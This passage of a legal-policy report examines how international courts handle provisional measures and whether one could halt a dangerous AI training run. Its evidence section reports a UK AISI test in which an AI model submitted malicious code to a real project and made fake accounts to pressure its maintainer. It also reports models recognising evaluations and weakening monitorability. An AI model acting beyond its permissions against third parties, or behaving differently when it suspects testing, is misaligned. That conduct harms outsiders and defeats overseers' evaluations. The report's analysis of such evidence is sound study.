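The court used to work through the conditions in order and stop when a request failed one. It departed from this approach in three recent refusals. When Nicaragua asked it in April 2024 to stop German arms exports to Israel, it concluded only that the circumstances did not require an order. A Verfassungsblog (2024) commentary called the decision "almost entirely devoid of reasoning". A month later the court turned Mexico down on urgency and irreparable harm alone. NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025) records the third refusal, by thirteen votes to two, when Equatorial Guinea was trying to get back property that French courts had confiscated. The judges considered only plausibility, although both sides had argued at length about jurisdiction.

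Foysal calls this a "pick and choose" approach in a Verfassungsblog article and collects complaints from the court's judges. Julia Sebutinde found it "strange" and Abdulqawi Yusuf "unsound". Dire Tladi had accepted it in Nicaragua's case but objected in Equatorial Guinea's, because the court did not explain why it had examined only one particular condition. In a declaration published by the ICJ (2024), Georg Nolte wrote that an applicant must meet every condition, but that this does not entitle the court to pick any one of them and refuse on that ground alone.

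ASIL's *ICJ's Provisional Measures Approach in Nicaragua v. Germany* argues that the court's practice of refusing requests without considering every condition is not very new, since it had done so at least five times in the previous decade. The practice also saves time, and an applicant that fails on urgency gains nothing from a finding that its rights were plausible.

A state whose request is refused might benefit from knowing the reasons if it plans to ask again. It could learn from them whether to look for a better treaty or better evidence. A state can repeat its request when the facts change, which with AI would happen every few weeks. Foysal points out that a court that skipped part of the analysis the first time may then have to do it.

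### Three other tests

ITLOS asks applicants to show roughly the same things, but it has kept to the less demanding version of plausibility. Its latest order, from July 2026, came from its chamber for deep-seabed mining disputes. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which had a contract to explore for minerals, had sued the International Seabed Authority, which supervises such contracts. The Authority was investigating whether NORI had broken its contract. NORI argued that the investigation was unfair and wanted it suspended.

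According to the order of ITLOS (2026), the two sides disagreed about what had to be plausible. The Authority wanted some evidence that a breach was plausible. NORI replied that courts do not want such hearings to become "dress rehearsals for the merits". The chamber repeated that it need only decide whether the rights were plausible. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order* (2026) reports that the chamber found NORI's right to a fair process plausible and pointed out that the Authority's own council had instructed the investigators to respect it.

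Beamguard argues that the lighter test works for ITLOS because it applies one specialised treaty, whereas the ICJ hears almost any kind of dispute. If so, a court set up under an AI treaty could use the lighter test too. ITLOS can also issue orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. This ground does not depend on the applicant's own rights, and the harm need not be irreparable. An AI treaty could include a similar ground for serious harm to the public, but this would make bad orders easier to get as well as good ones.

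The European Court of Human Rights rewrote its rule in 2023 and 2024, so that it now speaks of "exceptional circumstances" and an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The number of orders then fell from 1,419 to 371 in a single year, and Beamguard attributes the rise in the share of refusals to the stricter standard. The court's own figures suggest a different explanation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rule 39 requests listed by respondent State* shows that 1,297 of the orders in 2023 were against Belgium, mostly for asylum seekers whom it had left without housing. By 2025 there were four. The European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) gives the newest totals. (The court's tables sometimes differ from each other by a case.)

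| Year | Granted | Dismissed | Granted, without Belgium | Dismissed, without Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,419 | 359 | 121 | 339 |
| 2024 | 371 | 347 | 126 | 337 |
| 2025 | 222 | 495 | 218 | 483 |

Excluding cases against Belgium, the court granted about 26 per cent of the requests it ruled on in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025. Whether the court appears to have become stricter depends on whether Poland is counted. In 2025, 114 of the orders were against Poland, all of them about its borders, and excluding Poland as well lowers that year's share to 19 per cent. These figures are very weak evidence of the new rule's effect, because one country's crisis can swing the total.

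Of the 222 interim measures that the European Court of Human Rights ordered in 2025, 187 concerned borders, expulsions and extraditions, according to its *Interim measures accepted*. The court never rules on the danger in most requests, because they fall outside the rule on interim measures, as 1,984 did that year. In one week of May 2026, it considered 76 requests, of which 69 fell outside the rule and none succeeded, according to its *Interim Measures* (2026). A person who feared a training run in Europe would have to show a danger to themselves in particular, so their request would probably fall outside the rule too.

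The Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires "extreme gravity and urgency" and a need to avoid irreparable damage. Beamguard considers this test less stringent than the European one, and the court uses its power much more broadly than the European court does. It has no separate plausibility condition, and it can respond to problems that affect a whole group, such as the treatment of prisoners. It would probably be the most open of the existing human rights courts to an argument about a danger to the public, but neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction.

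### Whether binding orders changed what states ask for

After LaGrand, some judges predicted that states would ask for more orders and that the court would become more careful about giving them. Saengkrai and Yüksel tested this on every ICJ case between states from 1947 to 2024. Of the 164 cases, 60 included a request for provisional measures. States usually ask for several measures at once, and the requests in those cases contained 252 separate items. The court granted 38 in full and 67 in part, refused 135, and made no decision on 12. It also ordered 33 measures that nobody had asked for.

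Two of the seven hypotheses were that states would make requests in more of their cases after 2001 and would ask for more items. The other five were that the court would grant fewer requests, grant fewer in full, grant more in part, order fewer measures on its own initiative, and show this caution mainly in cases without fighting or a threat to human life.

States requested measures in 33 per cent of cases before 2001 and 42 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lists of requested measures clearly grew longer, from an average of 2.8 items per case to 5.9. The court ordered at least one measure in 39 per cent of the cases with a request before 2001 and in 67 per cent afterwards.

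The caution appears only in the court's decisions on individual items. In cases involving neither armed hostilities nor a threat to life or physical safety, the estimated chance that the court would refuse an item rose by about 30 percentage points, and the chance that it would grant one in full fell by about 15. In cases about human life, the chances of a grant or a refusal hardly changed. The number of measures that nobody had requested fell from 23 to 10.

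Saengkrai and Yüksel say they have found a correlation but cannot show that LaGrand caused it. States now hire specialist law firms that routinely ask for provisional measures, and they may have learned from watching each other. Longer lists of requested measures could also explain much of the apparent caution, because a state that asks for six things, two of them far-fetched, will get more refusals even if the court has not changed. Saengkrai and Yüksel answer that longer lists would not explain why the court adds fewer measures of its own, but they might, since a longer list leaves the court less to add.

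If a state worried about AI presented a training run as unfair competition or a breach of a trade treaty, its request would be the type for which refusals have risen most. The state would do better to argue that lives are at risk, if it can support that, and to ask for one or two measures.

### Requests made for tactical reasons

The ICJ has to deal with requests for provisional measures before its other cases, so each request delays hearings in those cases. In 2025 its president, Yuji Iwasawa, warned states not to use the procedure as a "litigation tactic" for arguing the main case early. States have reason to try, because an order gives a government something to show newspapers and other courts within weeks, and the ICJ has never punished a state for a failed request.

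A recent judgment has made the tactic more attractive. In 2017 the court ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In 2024 it held that Ukraine had not proved that banning the Mejlis was racial discrimination, but that Russia had broken the law by ignoring the order. As Saengkrai and Yüksel observe, an applicant that expects the other side to disobey an order can now win a finding against that side by proving only that the applicant's own rights were plausible and in danger.

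NORI's case raised the same suspicion. Its sister company is applying for an American licence to mine the seabed outside the UN system, and a Greenpeace campaigner called the lawsuit a "distraction tactic". Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, thinks the company was genuinely protecting its rights and also putting pressure on the Authority at a convenient moment. The chamber sensibly let the investigation continue but told the Authority to explain its questions and give NORI a fair chance to answer them. It also refused to make NORI pay the Authority's costs.

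An AI developer under investigation by an international inspectorate might well ask a court to halt the inspection instead of the training run. A government could also request a pause mainly to let its own companies catch up.

Some of this should arguably be tolerated, because a court can give priority to emergencies only if states are free to bring them. If a failed request led to a fine, a small state with alarming but incomplete evidence would be the most likely to stay away, while a rich state would treat the fine as a business expense. Saengkrai and Yüksel add that calling a request an "abuse" wrongly assumes that everybody agrees on what provisional measures are for. A state's motives are also a poor guide to danger. An American run might be dangerous even if China would be delighted to see it stopped. The five conditions at least require the court to consider the danger.

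### One training run and the five conditions

In a hypothetical case, an American company is one month into a three-month training run in Texas and has announced that it will publish the model's weights. Someone leaks a test in which an early checkpoint gave accurate help with making a dangerous virus. Canada asks the ICJ to halt the run.

The request fails because the United States has not consented to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the court would probably not discuss the virus. The court treated Sudan's request the same way in 2025. A request about a run in China would also fail for lack of consent.

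Japan, like Canada, accepts the court's general jurisdiction with some exceptions. If the data centre were in Japan instead and none of the exceptions applied, Canada could probably show prima facie jurisdiction. It would need to complain to Japan before filing, because the court has to see that a dispute exists.

Whether Canada's claim is plausible depends on which version of the test the judges use. Canada can argue that Japan must not knowingly let its territory be used to cause serious harm abroad, and under the 2009 test that might be enough. Under the stricter test, Canada also needs some evidence that Japan is failing in this duty, and it has only one leaked test of an unfinished model. Japan would say that the developer will add safeguards before release and that its own officials are looking into it. Unlike The Gambia, Canada would have no UN report to counter this. A request to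 halt the run could well fail on plausibility.

The link is also a problem because Canada mainly fears that strangers will download the model, and the court can prevent that by forbidding publication while training continues. To justify stopping the training, Canada would have to show that the run is dangerous even before publication, for example because thieves are likely to steal the checkpoints or the developer might lose control of the model.

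Irreparable harm is the easiest condition to meet, at least when the harm would come from publishing the weights, because published copies can't be recalled. The timing part of urgency is also easy to show. Finland lost because the bridge would not be finished until after the judgment, but a three-month training run will end years before one. Showing that the risk is real is harder. If Japan promised the court that the company would keep the weights private until the judgment, Canada would probably lose on urgency, but it would then have a binding promise that covered most of what it feared.

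## Deciding when the danger is uncertain

In the imaginary case against Japan, Canada would struggle most to show that the danger is real. Japan would bring its own experts, who would call the leaked test meaningless. Judges trained in law would then have to choose between the two sides within weeks. International courts have faced this problem in cases about fish, nuclear fuel, paper mills and a particle accelerator, and they mostly avoided deciding which experts were right.

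### Catch limits for a depleted fish

Australia, New Zealand and Japan share the catch of southern bluefin tuna under a 1993 convention. In 1998 and 1999 Japan caught extra fish under what it called an experimental fishing programme, saying it needed them to find out how well the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand thought the programme might endanger the stock. On 30 July 1999 they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop the programme immediately, to reduce Japan's normal catch by the amount it had already taken in the experiments, and to make all three countries follow the "precautionary principle" until the dispute was over.

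Under the precautionary principle, also called the precautionary approach, governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to delay protecting against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, adds that the protection should be cost-effective. The principle does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify action.

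Japan answered that the dispute was scientific rather than legal. It wanted six more months of negotiations, after which a panel of independent scientists would settle any remaining disagreements. The judges heard one expert, John Beddington of Imperial College London. Australia and New Zealand called him, and Japan's lawyer cross-examined him.

According to ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the three governments agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history, but disagreed about whether the experimental catch would make things worse. The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but they thought the parties should act with "prudence and caution". Four weeks after the request, they voted eighteen to four to hold all three countries to the quotas they had last agreed, which for Japan meant 6,065 tonnes a year. They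 also voted twenty to two to ban experimental fishing unless the other parties agreed to it or the catch counted against the quota.

The judges did not use the words "precautionary principle" in their own reasoning. Tullio Treves, one of the majority, wrote separately that precaution is inherent in the idea of provisional measures, and pointed out that the legal term for them in Italian and Spanish contains the word for caution. In August 2000 the arbitrators who took over the case decided they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

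AI developers argue, much as Japan did, that they must build powerful models to learn how dangerous such models are. A court could respond similarly by letting the developer test an existing checkpoint while forbidding further training. But the tuna case was easier, because everyone agreed that the stock was in trouble and the order mainly held Japan to a limit it had already accepted. A government hosting a training run would probably not have agreed that the run was dangerous or accepted a limit on it.

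### Refusals in the Irish Sea and on the River Uruguay

Two years later ITLOS refused to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the coast facing Ireland, to make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). Ireland feared radioactive pollution of the Irish Sea. According to *The Mox Plant Case* (2003), its requests included the immediate suspension of the plant's authorisation and a guarantee that no radioactive material would move. Britain replied that Ireland had no proof of serious harm, and promised that no fuel would leave the plant before October 2002.

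ITLOS issued its order, *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), 24 days after the request. The judges did not think the matter urgent enough to suspend the plant in the short time before arbitrators could take over. But they held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to cooperate. The governments had to exchange information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate, as a minister told Parliament that month (Hansard, 2001). Britain started the plant before the end of the year.

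The same phrase led to catch limits in the tuna case and an exchange of documents in the plant case. The judges did not explain the difference, but the damage was already visible in the tuna case, whereas Britain denied that the plant would cause any.

An order like the one about Sellafield would be a useful fallback for AI. The training run would continue, but the government would have to hand over test results and let outsiders watch for warning signs. Canada could then make a second request with better evidence. This would work only if the danger developed slowly enough to allow that request, and the theft of a model's weights would happen too quickly.

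The ICJ gave Argentina even less in the pulp mills case. In May 2006 Argentina asked it to suspend the building of two mills on the Uruguayan side of the river. The judges refused in July, by fourteen votes to one. Argentina was worried about pollution, but the first mill would not open until August 2007, and it had not shown that the building work did irreparable harm. As with Denmark's bridge, the court warned Uruguay that it was building at its own risk.

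Uruguay then asked the court to make Argentina clear the roads and bridges between the two countries, which Argentine protesters had blocked. In January 2007 the judges refused that request too, again by fourteen to one, partly because the construction was progressing well despite the blockades.

In its final judgment in 2010, the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river. The judges added that a precautionary approach might help them interpret the river treaty, but that it did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Unless a treaty says otherwise, then, the applicant has to prove that a model is dangerous, and a precautionary approach would not force the developer to prove it safe.

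A checkpoint from halfway through a training run is a working model, which somebody could steal or the developer could use inside the company. This weakens the argument that a model harms nobody until its developer deploys it. A government defending a training run would probably make that argument and cite the International Court of Justice's 2006 refusal to halt construction of two pulp mills in Uruguay, but a half-built mill, unlike a checkpoint, cannot operate.

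### The collider that might have ended the world

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator under the border between France and Switzerland. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics feared it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the intergovernmental laboratory that runs it, said there was "no conceivable danger". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the lawsuits that followed. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gave CERN immunity. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed another for lack of jurisdiction, although she accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

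Critics also asked the European Court of Human Rights for provisional measures to stop the collider from operating. The court refused on 29 August 2008 in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. CERN sent the first beam around the ring twelve days later, and the collider has since run for years without harming anyone.

No court ever ruled on the danger itself, so Johnson, a law professor, tried to work out how one could. Under one American test, a judge can order a halt before trial if the applicant raises "serious questions" and would suffer much more from a refusal than the other side would from the order. The end of the world would be far worse than leaving an accelerator idle, so the case depends on whether the questions are serious. Johnson thinks a judge has no direct way to determine that. The main safety paper was too hard even for most physicists to understand, and the hearing could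 take place ten days after CERN received notice.

Expert witnesses would not help much. According to Johnson, nearly all of them would fear for either their careers or their lives. American judges can exclude unreliable experts by asking whether a theory is testable, peer-reviewed, and accepted in its field. But the only decisive test of the black hole theory was the experiment the critics wanted to stop, and acceptance by particle physicists means little when they are accused of misjudging the risk of their own project.

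An AI case would differ from the collider case in that the heads of several leading AI companies have themselves said the technology could be catastrophic, while the collider's critics were mostly outsiders. A judge could hardly treat the worry as eccentric. But those executives would probably testify that their own current training run was safe.

Johnson's solution is for judges to examine the people instead of the physics. They would ask:

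- whether the underlying theory is too new or unsettled to support a promise of safety;
- whether the calculations and data are likely to contain mistakes;
- whether groupthink or the organisation's culture could have led people to overlook a danger;
- whether money or ambition could have influenced them.

Johnson thinks CERN was too confident that its new collider was safe, given that the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 the argument was that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider might make them. The next argument was that the black holes would evaporate, but a respected pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. By 2008 the argument relied partly on observations of certain dead stars. Johnson still considers a disaster unlikely, and he takes no position on whether a court should have stopped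 the collider.

These questions suit AI rather well, even though they take time to answer. A judge does not need to understand neural networks to ask whether a developer relaxed its own safety rules just before a launch, or whether its safety staff have ever stopped one. One could object that the questions would make almost any ambitious project look suspicious, and that good scientists also replace their arguments when they find flaws in them.

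### Two ways to be wrong

A judge ruling in an emergency may halt something harmless or fail to halt something dangerous. *Provisional Measures* (Collins, 2016), a report for an association of international lawyers, quotes the English judge Leonard Hoffmann, who thought the judge should choose the option that risks less injustice if it turns out to be wrong.

American lawyers have made the idea more exact. In *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978), the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that courts should try to minimise the irreparable loss of rights that they can expect from deciding in a hurry. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in 1986, in a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. The court should grant the order if

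P × (harm from wrongly refusing) > (1 − P) × (harm from wrongly granting)

Here P is the probability that the applicant is in the right. The left side is the expected harm from refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from granting it. Rearranging shows that the court should grant the order if P is greater than the harm from wrongly granting it divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly refusing it. If the two harms are equal, the applicant needs to be more likely right than wrong. If a wrong refusal would do nine times as much harm as a wrong order, a probability above 10 per cent is enough.

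One of Posner's colleagues dissented, objecting that the formula gave a false impression of precision. Posner answered that it only described what judges already did. International courts do not calculate this way, and the conditions they apply could lead them to refuse an order that would be justified under the formula.

For an AI pause, P is best read as the probability that the run is dangerous. This changes the question slightly, since a run could be dangerous without breaking international law. The harm from wrongly refusing a pause is the loss from the disaster multiplied by the chance that the pause would have prevented it. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a pause would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, the harm is $100 billion.

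### An illustrative pause

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is training a model on 100,000 chips, each of which costs $2 an hour. A court stops the run for 30 days, or 720 hours, so the idle chips cost $144 million. If the run is dangerous, the pause averts an expected loss of $100 billion. The threshold is 0.144 divided by 100.144, or about 0.14 per cent, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance that the run is dangerous is more than about one in 700.

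The chips might cost less than this, since the developer could use them for other work during the pause. But their cost is probably the smallest downside of a pause. People would have to wait longer for whatever good the model would do, and rivals might keep training. The table adds these downsides.

| Illustrative assumptions | Cost of a needless pause | Loss averted if the run is dangerous | Pause pays above |
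|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, idle chips only | $0.144 billion | $100 billion | 0.14% |
| 90 days, idle chips only | $0.432 billion | $100 billion | 0.43% |
| 30 days, with $5 billion of delayed benefits | $5.144 billion | $100 billion | 4.9% |
| As above, but rivals continue and the pause averts only a tenth as much | $5.144 billion | $10 billion | 34% |
| As above, and the developer loses a lead worth $10 billion | $15.144 billion | $10 billion | 60% |

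Tripling the length of the pause hardly changes the threshold. But if another company will build the same dangerous model a month later, stopping the first one achieves little, so the threshold rises from under 5 per cent to 34 per cent. This is a strong argument for orders that cover every developer doing the same kind of work, and for doubting the value of an order against one company.

The last row is more debatable. When a developer loses its lead, its rival gains one, so the world may lose nothing unless the rival is more careless. But the respondent's government would certainly count the respondent's loss, and a court deciding between two states presumably would too.

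A low threshold also means many false alarms. If a court ordered a pause whenever the danger was just above 0.14 per cent, it would stop nearly 700 harmless runs for every dangerous one. This is acceptable under the formula, because 700 pauses at $144 million each cost about as much as the one disaster they avert. But the formula doesn't account for governments' willingness to comply, and they would probably stop obeying the orders long before there had been 700 pauses.

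### When the imagined loss is enormous

The formula seems to justify a pause whenever the feared loss is large enough. Johnson shows how easily this happens with an example in which the end of the world is an infinite loss and physicists say there is "no significant risk" of it. The expected loss is zero if they mean that the probability is zero, but infinite if they mean that it is one in a trillion.

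Using finite numbers helps less than one might hope. When Posner tried this for an earlier American collider, he valued human extinction, conservatively, at a loss of $600 trillion, put the risk at one in ten million a year, and found that the project would lose $100 million overall. Johnson assumed a somewhat higher value for the research and a somewhat lower value for each human life, and the same project showed a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson also tried a more usual value of $5 million a life, which put the loss from extinction at $30 quadrillion. With that loss, the 30-day AI pause in the example would be worth its cost at a probability of about one in 200 million, which nobody can distinguish from a probability a thousand times smaller.

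A developer could also multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss to argue against a pause. It could say that its model might find the cure for the next major pandemic, or that a pause would let a reckless rival dominate. If both the applicant and the respondent may argue this way, the formula can't settle whether to order a pause.

The most natural reply is to require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone multiplies the probability of a disaster by its size. The applicant would need facts about this particular run that an informed sceptic would take seriously, not merely a story in which it ends badly. A 1946 case from Kentucky shows the appeal of this rule. An American appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from undermining the mountain above its tracks, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Although that statement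 would halt every mine in the country if taken literally, the judges were responding to a demonstrated hazard whose timing was uncertain. The lower court had already found that the mountain might well slip, and trains ran beneath it.

An evidence threshold could prevent a pause when one is needed, because some dangers may give no warning that would convince a sceptic. A threshold low enough to catch all of them would also allow pauses on weak evidence, so whoever sets it has to accept either some missed dangers or some unnecessary pauses.

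Keeping the first order short also reduces the cost of a mistake. Stopping the run in the example for one week would waste $33.6 million worth of chip time instead of $144 million. But a short order is also easier to justify on weak evidence, so a sensible rule would require more evidence for each extension. Otherwise a court could renew a one-week pause for a year without ever having seen enough evidence to justify a pause that long.

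A short pause is most valuable if somebody uses it to learn more about the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Carrying on has an expected cost of $1 billion and abandoning the run costs $5 billion, so carrying on is the better of the two. Now suppose that a one-week pause costs $200 million in all, and that a test during that week catches 80 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Pausing to test, and abandoning the run only if the test flags it, has an expected cost of about $690 million, which is less than either alternative.

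The result depends heavily on how reliably the test detects dangerous runs. If it detects only 20 per cent of them, the expected cost of the same plan is about $1.26 billion, which gives the developer little or no advantage over carrying on.

### Evidence an applicant could bring in 2026

Governments can already test what a model can do, and they sometimes test models from other countries. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government centre CAISI rated a Chinese model's general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. A court would probably find this kind of report persuasive. But CAISI could test the model because its developer had published the weights on 16 June, and the report is dated 8 July, too late for a pause order to prevent the release. A foreign government can't test an unreleased model unless the developer or its government allows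 it.

Capability results also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, estimated in November 2025 that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two new models then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend.

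Experts may also agree on the scores and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to help secure important software first. Sceptics pointed out that an OpenAI model did about as well on many of the same tests and had caused no such alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear improvement in finding them. This was a careful outside review of a model that many people had already used, and a court assessing an unfinished model would have less evidence.

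Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its operators intend. In July 2026, one of AISI's tests turned into a real incident. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. This did no real-world harm.

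This is about the strongest evidence an applicant could currently have, because a government body saw the behaviour and published a report, and the developer confirmed it. It shows that a model can attack strangers without anyone telling it to. The applicant would also need to show that the next model will do so and that such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, which this evidence does not establish.

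Anthropic could also say that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test to examine this. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

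The opposite problem is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes a good result much harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model was pretending, since it could have behaved the same way without suspecting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 after the July incident because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

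Anthropic audited its models for cases in which awareness of being tested influenced their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the share of such cases was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a court would not know how far to discount the results.

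If a model can tell when it is being tested, that weakens a government's reassuring results more than an applicant's alarming ones. When a model misbehaves even though it suspects it is being watched, there is little reason to expect it to behave better when it thinks it is alone. But if the burden of proof stays on the applicant, where the ICJ left it in 2010, a court that trusted neither side's tests would probably refuse the order. Unreliable tests also make a short pause less useful, as in the example where the test caught only one dangerous run in five.

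Monitoring a model in use could reveal some of what tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control can no longer centre on tests before release, and should move towards gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Live monitoring also comes too late if the concern is the release of the model's weights.

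The remaining source of evidence is people inside the company, who may know about a bad result months before any government does. A whistleblower could provide internal test results, or messages in which managers overruled the safety staff, which is the kind of human evidence Johnson wants judges to examine. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to their managers or to state and federal authorities. It does not cover reports to a foreign government or an international court, and an employee who sent confidential files to Ottawa could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets. Judges would also have to consider whether the employee had a grudge or had seen only part of the evidence.

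An applicant would do best to combine several of these kinds of evidence. Canada's single leaked test would be much more convincing if a government institute had repeated it on the same checkpoint and an earlier model from the same developer had already caused an incident. It would be stronger still if the developer's published safety policy listed that kind of result as a reason to stop. The judges could then rely on the developer's own judgment of how dangerous such a result is, made before it had a training run to defend.

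## How fast orders have been issued

While Canada gathers its evidence, the training run in Japan continues. An order that comes after the run has finished or the weights are public may be useless even if it is correct. International courts have taken between one day and more than five months to decide on provisional measures. Regulators have stopped AI products in less than a week, but they were dealing with companies, not states.

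### Where the days go in The Hague

A state can ask the ICJ for provisional measures at any time while it has a case there, and most file the case and the request together. Under the court's rules, the request must give reasons, describe what could happen if the court refuses, and list the measures the state wants. The registrar, who runs the court's administration, immediately sends a copy to the other side. The request takes priority over all other cases, and if the judges are not sitting, the court must convene them "forthwith".

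The court then sets a hearing date that gives both governments a chance to be represented. The hearing usually lasts two or three days. Afterwards the judges deliberate in private, agree on a text in English and French, and vote on each measure. The president then reads the order in public. The rules set no deadline for the hearing or the decision.

South Africa filed its genocide case against Israel on 29 December 2023. The hearing began 13 days later and lasted two days, and the order came two weeks after it ended. In The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the hearing began after 29 days, and the judges issued the order 42 days after it ended. In 2008, Georgia waited 55 days for a hearing even though it had just fought a war with Russia. It got its order five days after the hearing ended.

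| Case | Court | Requested | Decided | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand | ICJ | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 |
| Paraguay v. United States (an execution in Virginia) | ICJ | 3 April 1998 | 9 April 1998 | 6 |
| South Africa v. Israel (Rafah offensive) | ICJ | 10 May 2024 | 24 May 2024 | 14 |
| Ukraine v. Russia | ICJ | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| South Africa v. Israel (additional measures) | ICJ | 6 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 22 |
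| MOX Plant | ITLOS | 9 November 2001 | 3 December 2001 | 24 |
| South Africa v. Israel (first request) | ICJ | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |
| Arctic Sunrise (a Greenpeace ship held by Russia) | ITLOS | 21 October 2013 | 22 November 2013 | 32 |
| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates (refused) | ICJ | 5 March 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 61 |
| Georgia v. Russia | ICJ | 14 August 2008 | 15 October 2008 | 62 |
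| The Gambia v. Myanmar | ICJ | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 |
| Canada and the Netherlands v. Syria | ICJ | 8 June 2023 | 16 November 2023 | 161 |

An order is supposed to take three or four weeks, but several of these took more than two months. The two fastest concerned executions with known dates, after which an order would have been pointless. The slowest concerned torture in Syrian prisons. The court had planned to hear that case in July but postponed the hearing to October at Syria's request. A respondent can therefore sometimes get a delay, and a government hosting a training run would have an obvious reason to ask for one.

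These figures don't include the time before the request. Ukraine filed two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and South Africa filed twelve weeks after the start of the war in Gaza. A state worried about an AI model would first have to hear about it and find lawyers and experts, which could easily take longer than the court takes to issue an order.

Priority also helps less when several requests arrive at once. According to Saengkrai and Yüksel, states had asked for provisional measures in only two of the court's 40 cases by 1970, but in 41 of 123 by 2010. In spring 2024 the court held hearings on three separate requests in less than six weeks. If AI produced a new emergency every month, the same fifteen judges would have to hear all of them.

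### The court's shortcuts

The fastest step available is one the president can take without the full court. Under Rule 74(4), the president can call on both sides to act in a way that will let any later order have its "appropriate effects". The president did so one day after Georgia's request in 2008 and three days after Ukraine's in 2022. For AI, this would mean asking the host government to make sure nobody publishes the weights before the judges decide.

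Lawyers generally regard such a call as a request, not a binding order. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after receiving one. But if a government let a developer publish the weights the day after the president's letter, it would find it harder to persuade the judges later that it had acted in good faith.

Rule 75(1) lets the International Court of Justice consider provisional measures on its own initiative. A version of this rule had existed since 1936, but the court first used it in the LaGrand case. It reasoned that it could act without a hearing in extreme urgency, and it issued its order the day after Germany filed. The American judge Stephen Schwebel did not vote against the order but had "profound reservations" about the procedure, because the court had acted on Germany's account alone. The court could also end up acting on one side's account of a leaked AI test. The host government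 would almost certainly dispute what the test meant, whereas nobody disputed that Arizona was about to execute LaGrand.

The court can change an existing order if the situation changes. It must let both sides comment, but they can do so in writing. In March 2024 it added to its order against Israel without a hearing.

Beamguard would ideally replace the ICJ's mandatory hearings with written argument, but more realistically proposes shorter hearings, more use of video and smaller panels of judges. These changes would save money, but dropping the hearing may not save much time. The March 2024 decision took 22 days without a hearing. Two months later, the court took only 14 days to decide on Israel's offensive in Rafah, even with a two-day hearing on South Africa's *Urgent Request for the Modification and Indication of Provisional Measures* (2024). Most of the time goes into preparing arguments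 and agreeing on the order, so smaller panels would probably help more. The ICJ already has a five-judge chamber for quick cases, but both states have to agree to use it.

### Deadlines at the law of the sea tribunal
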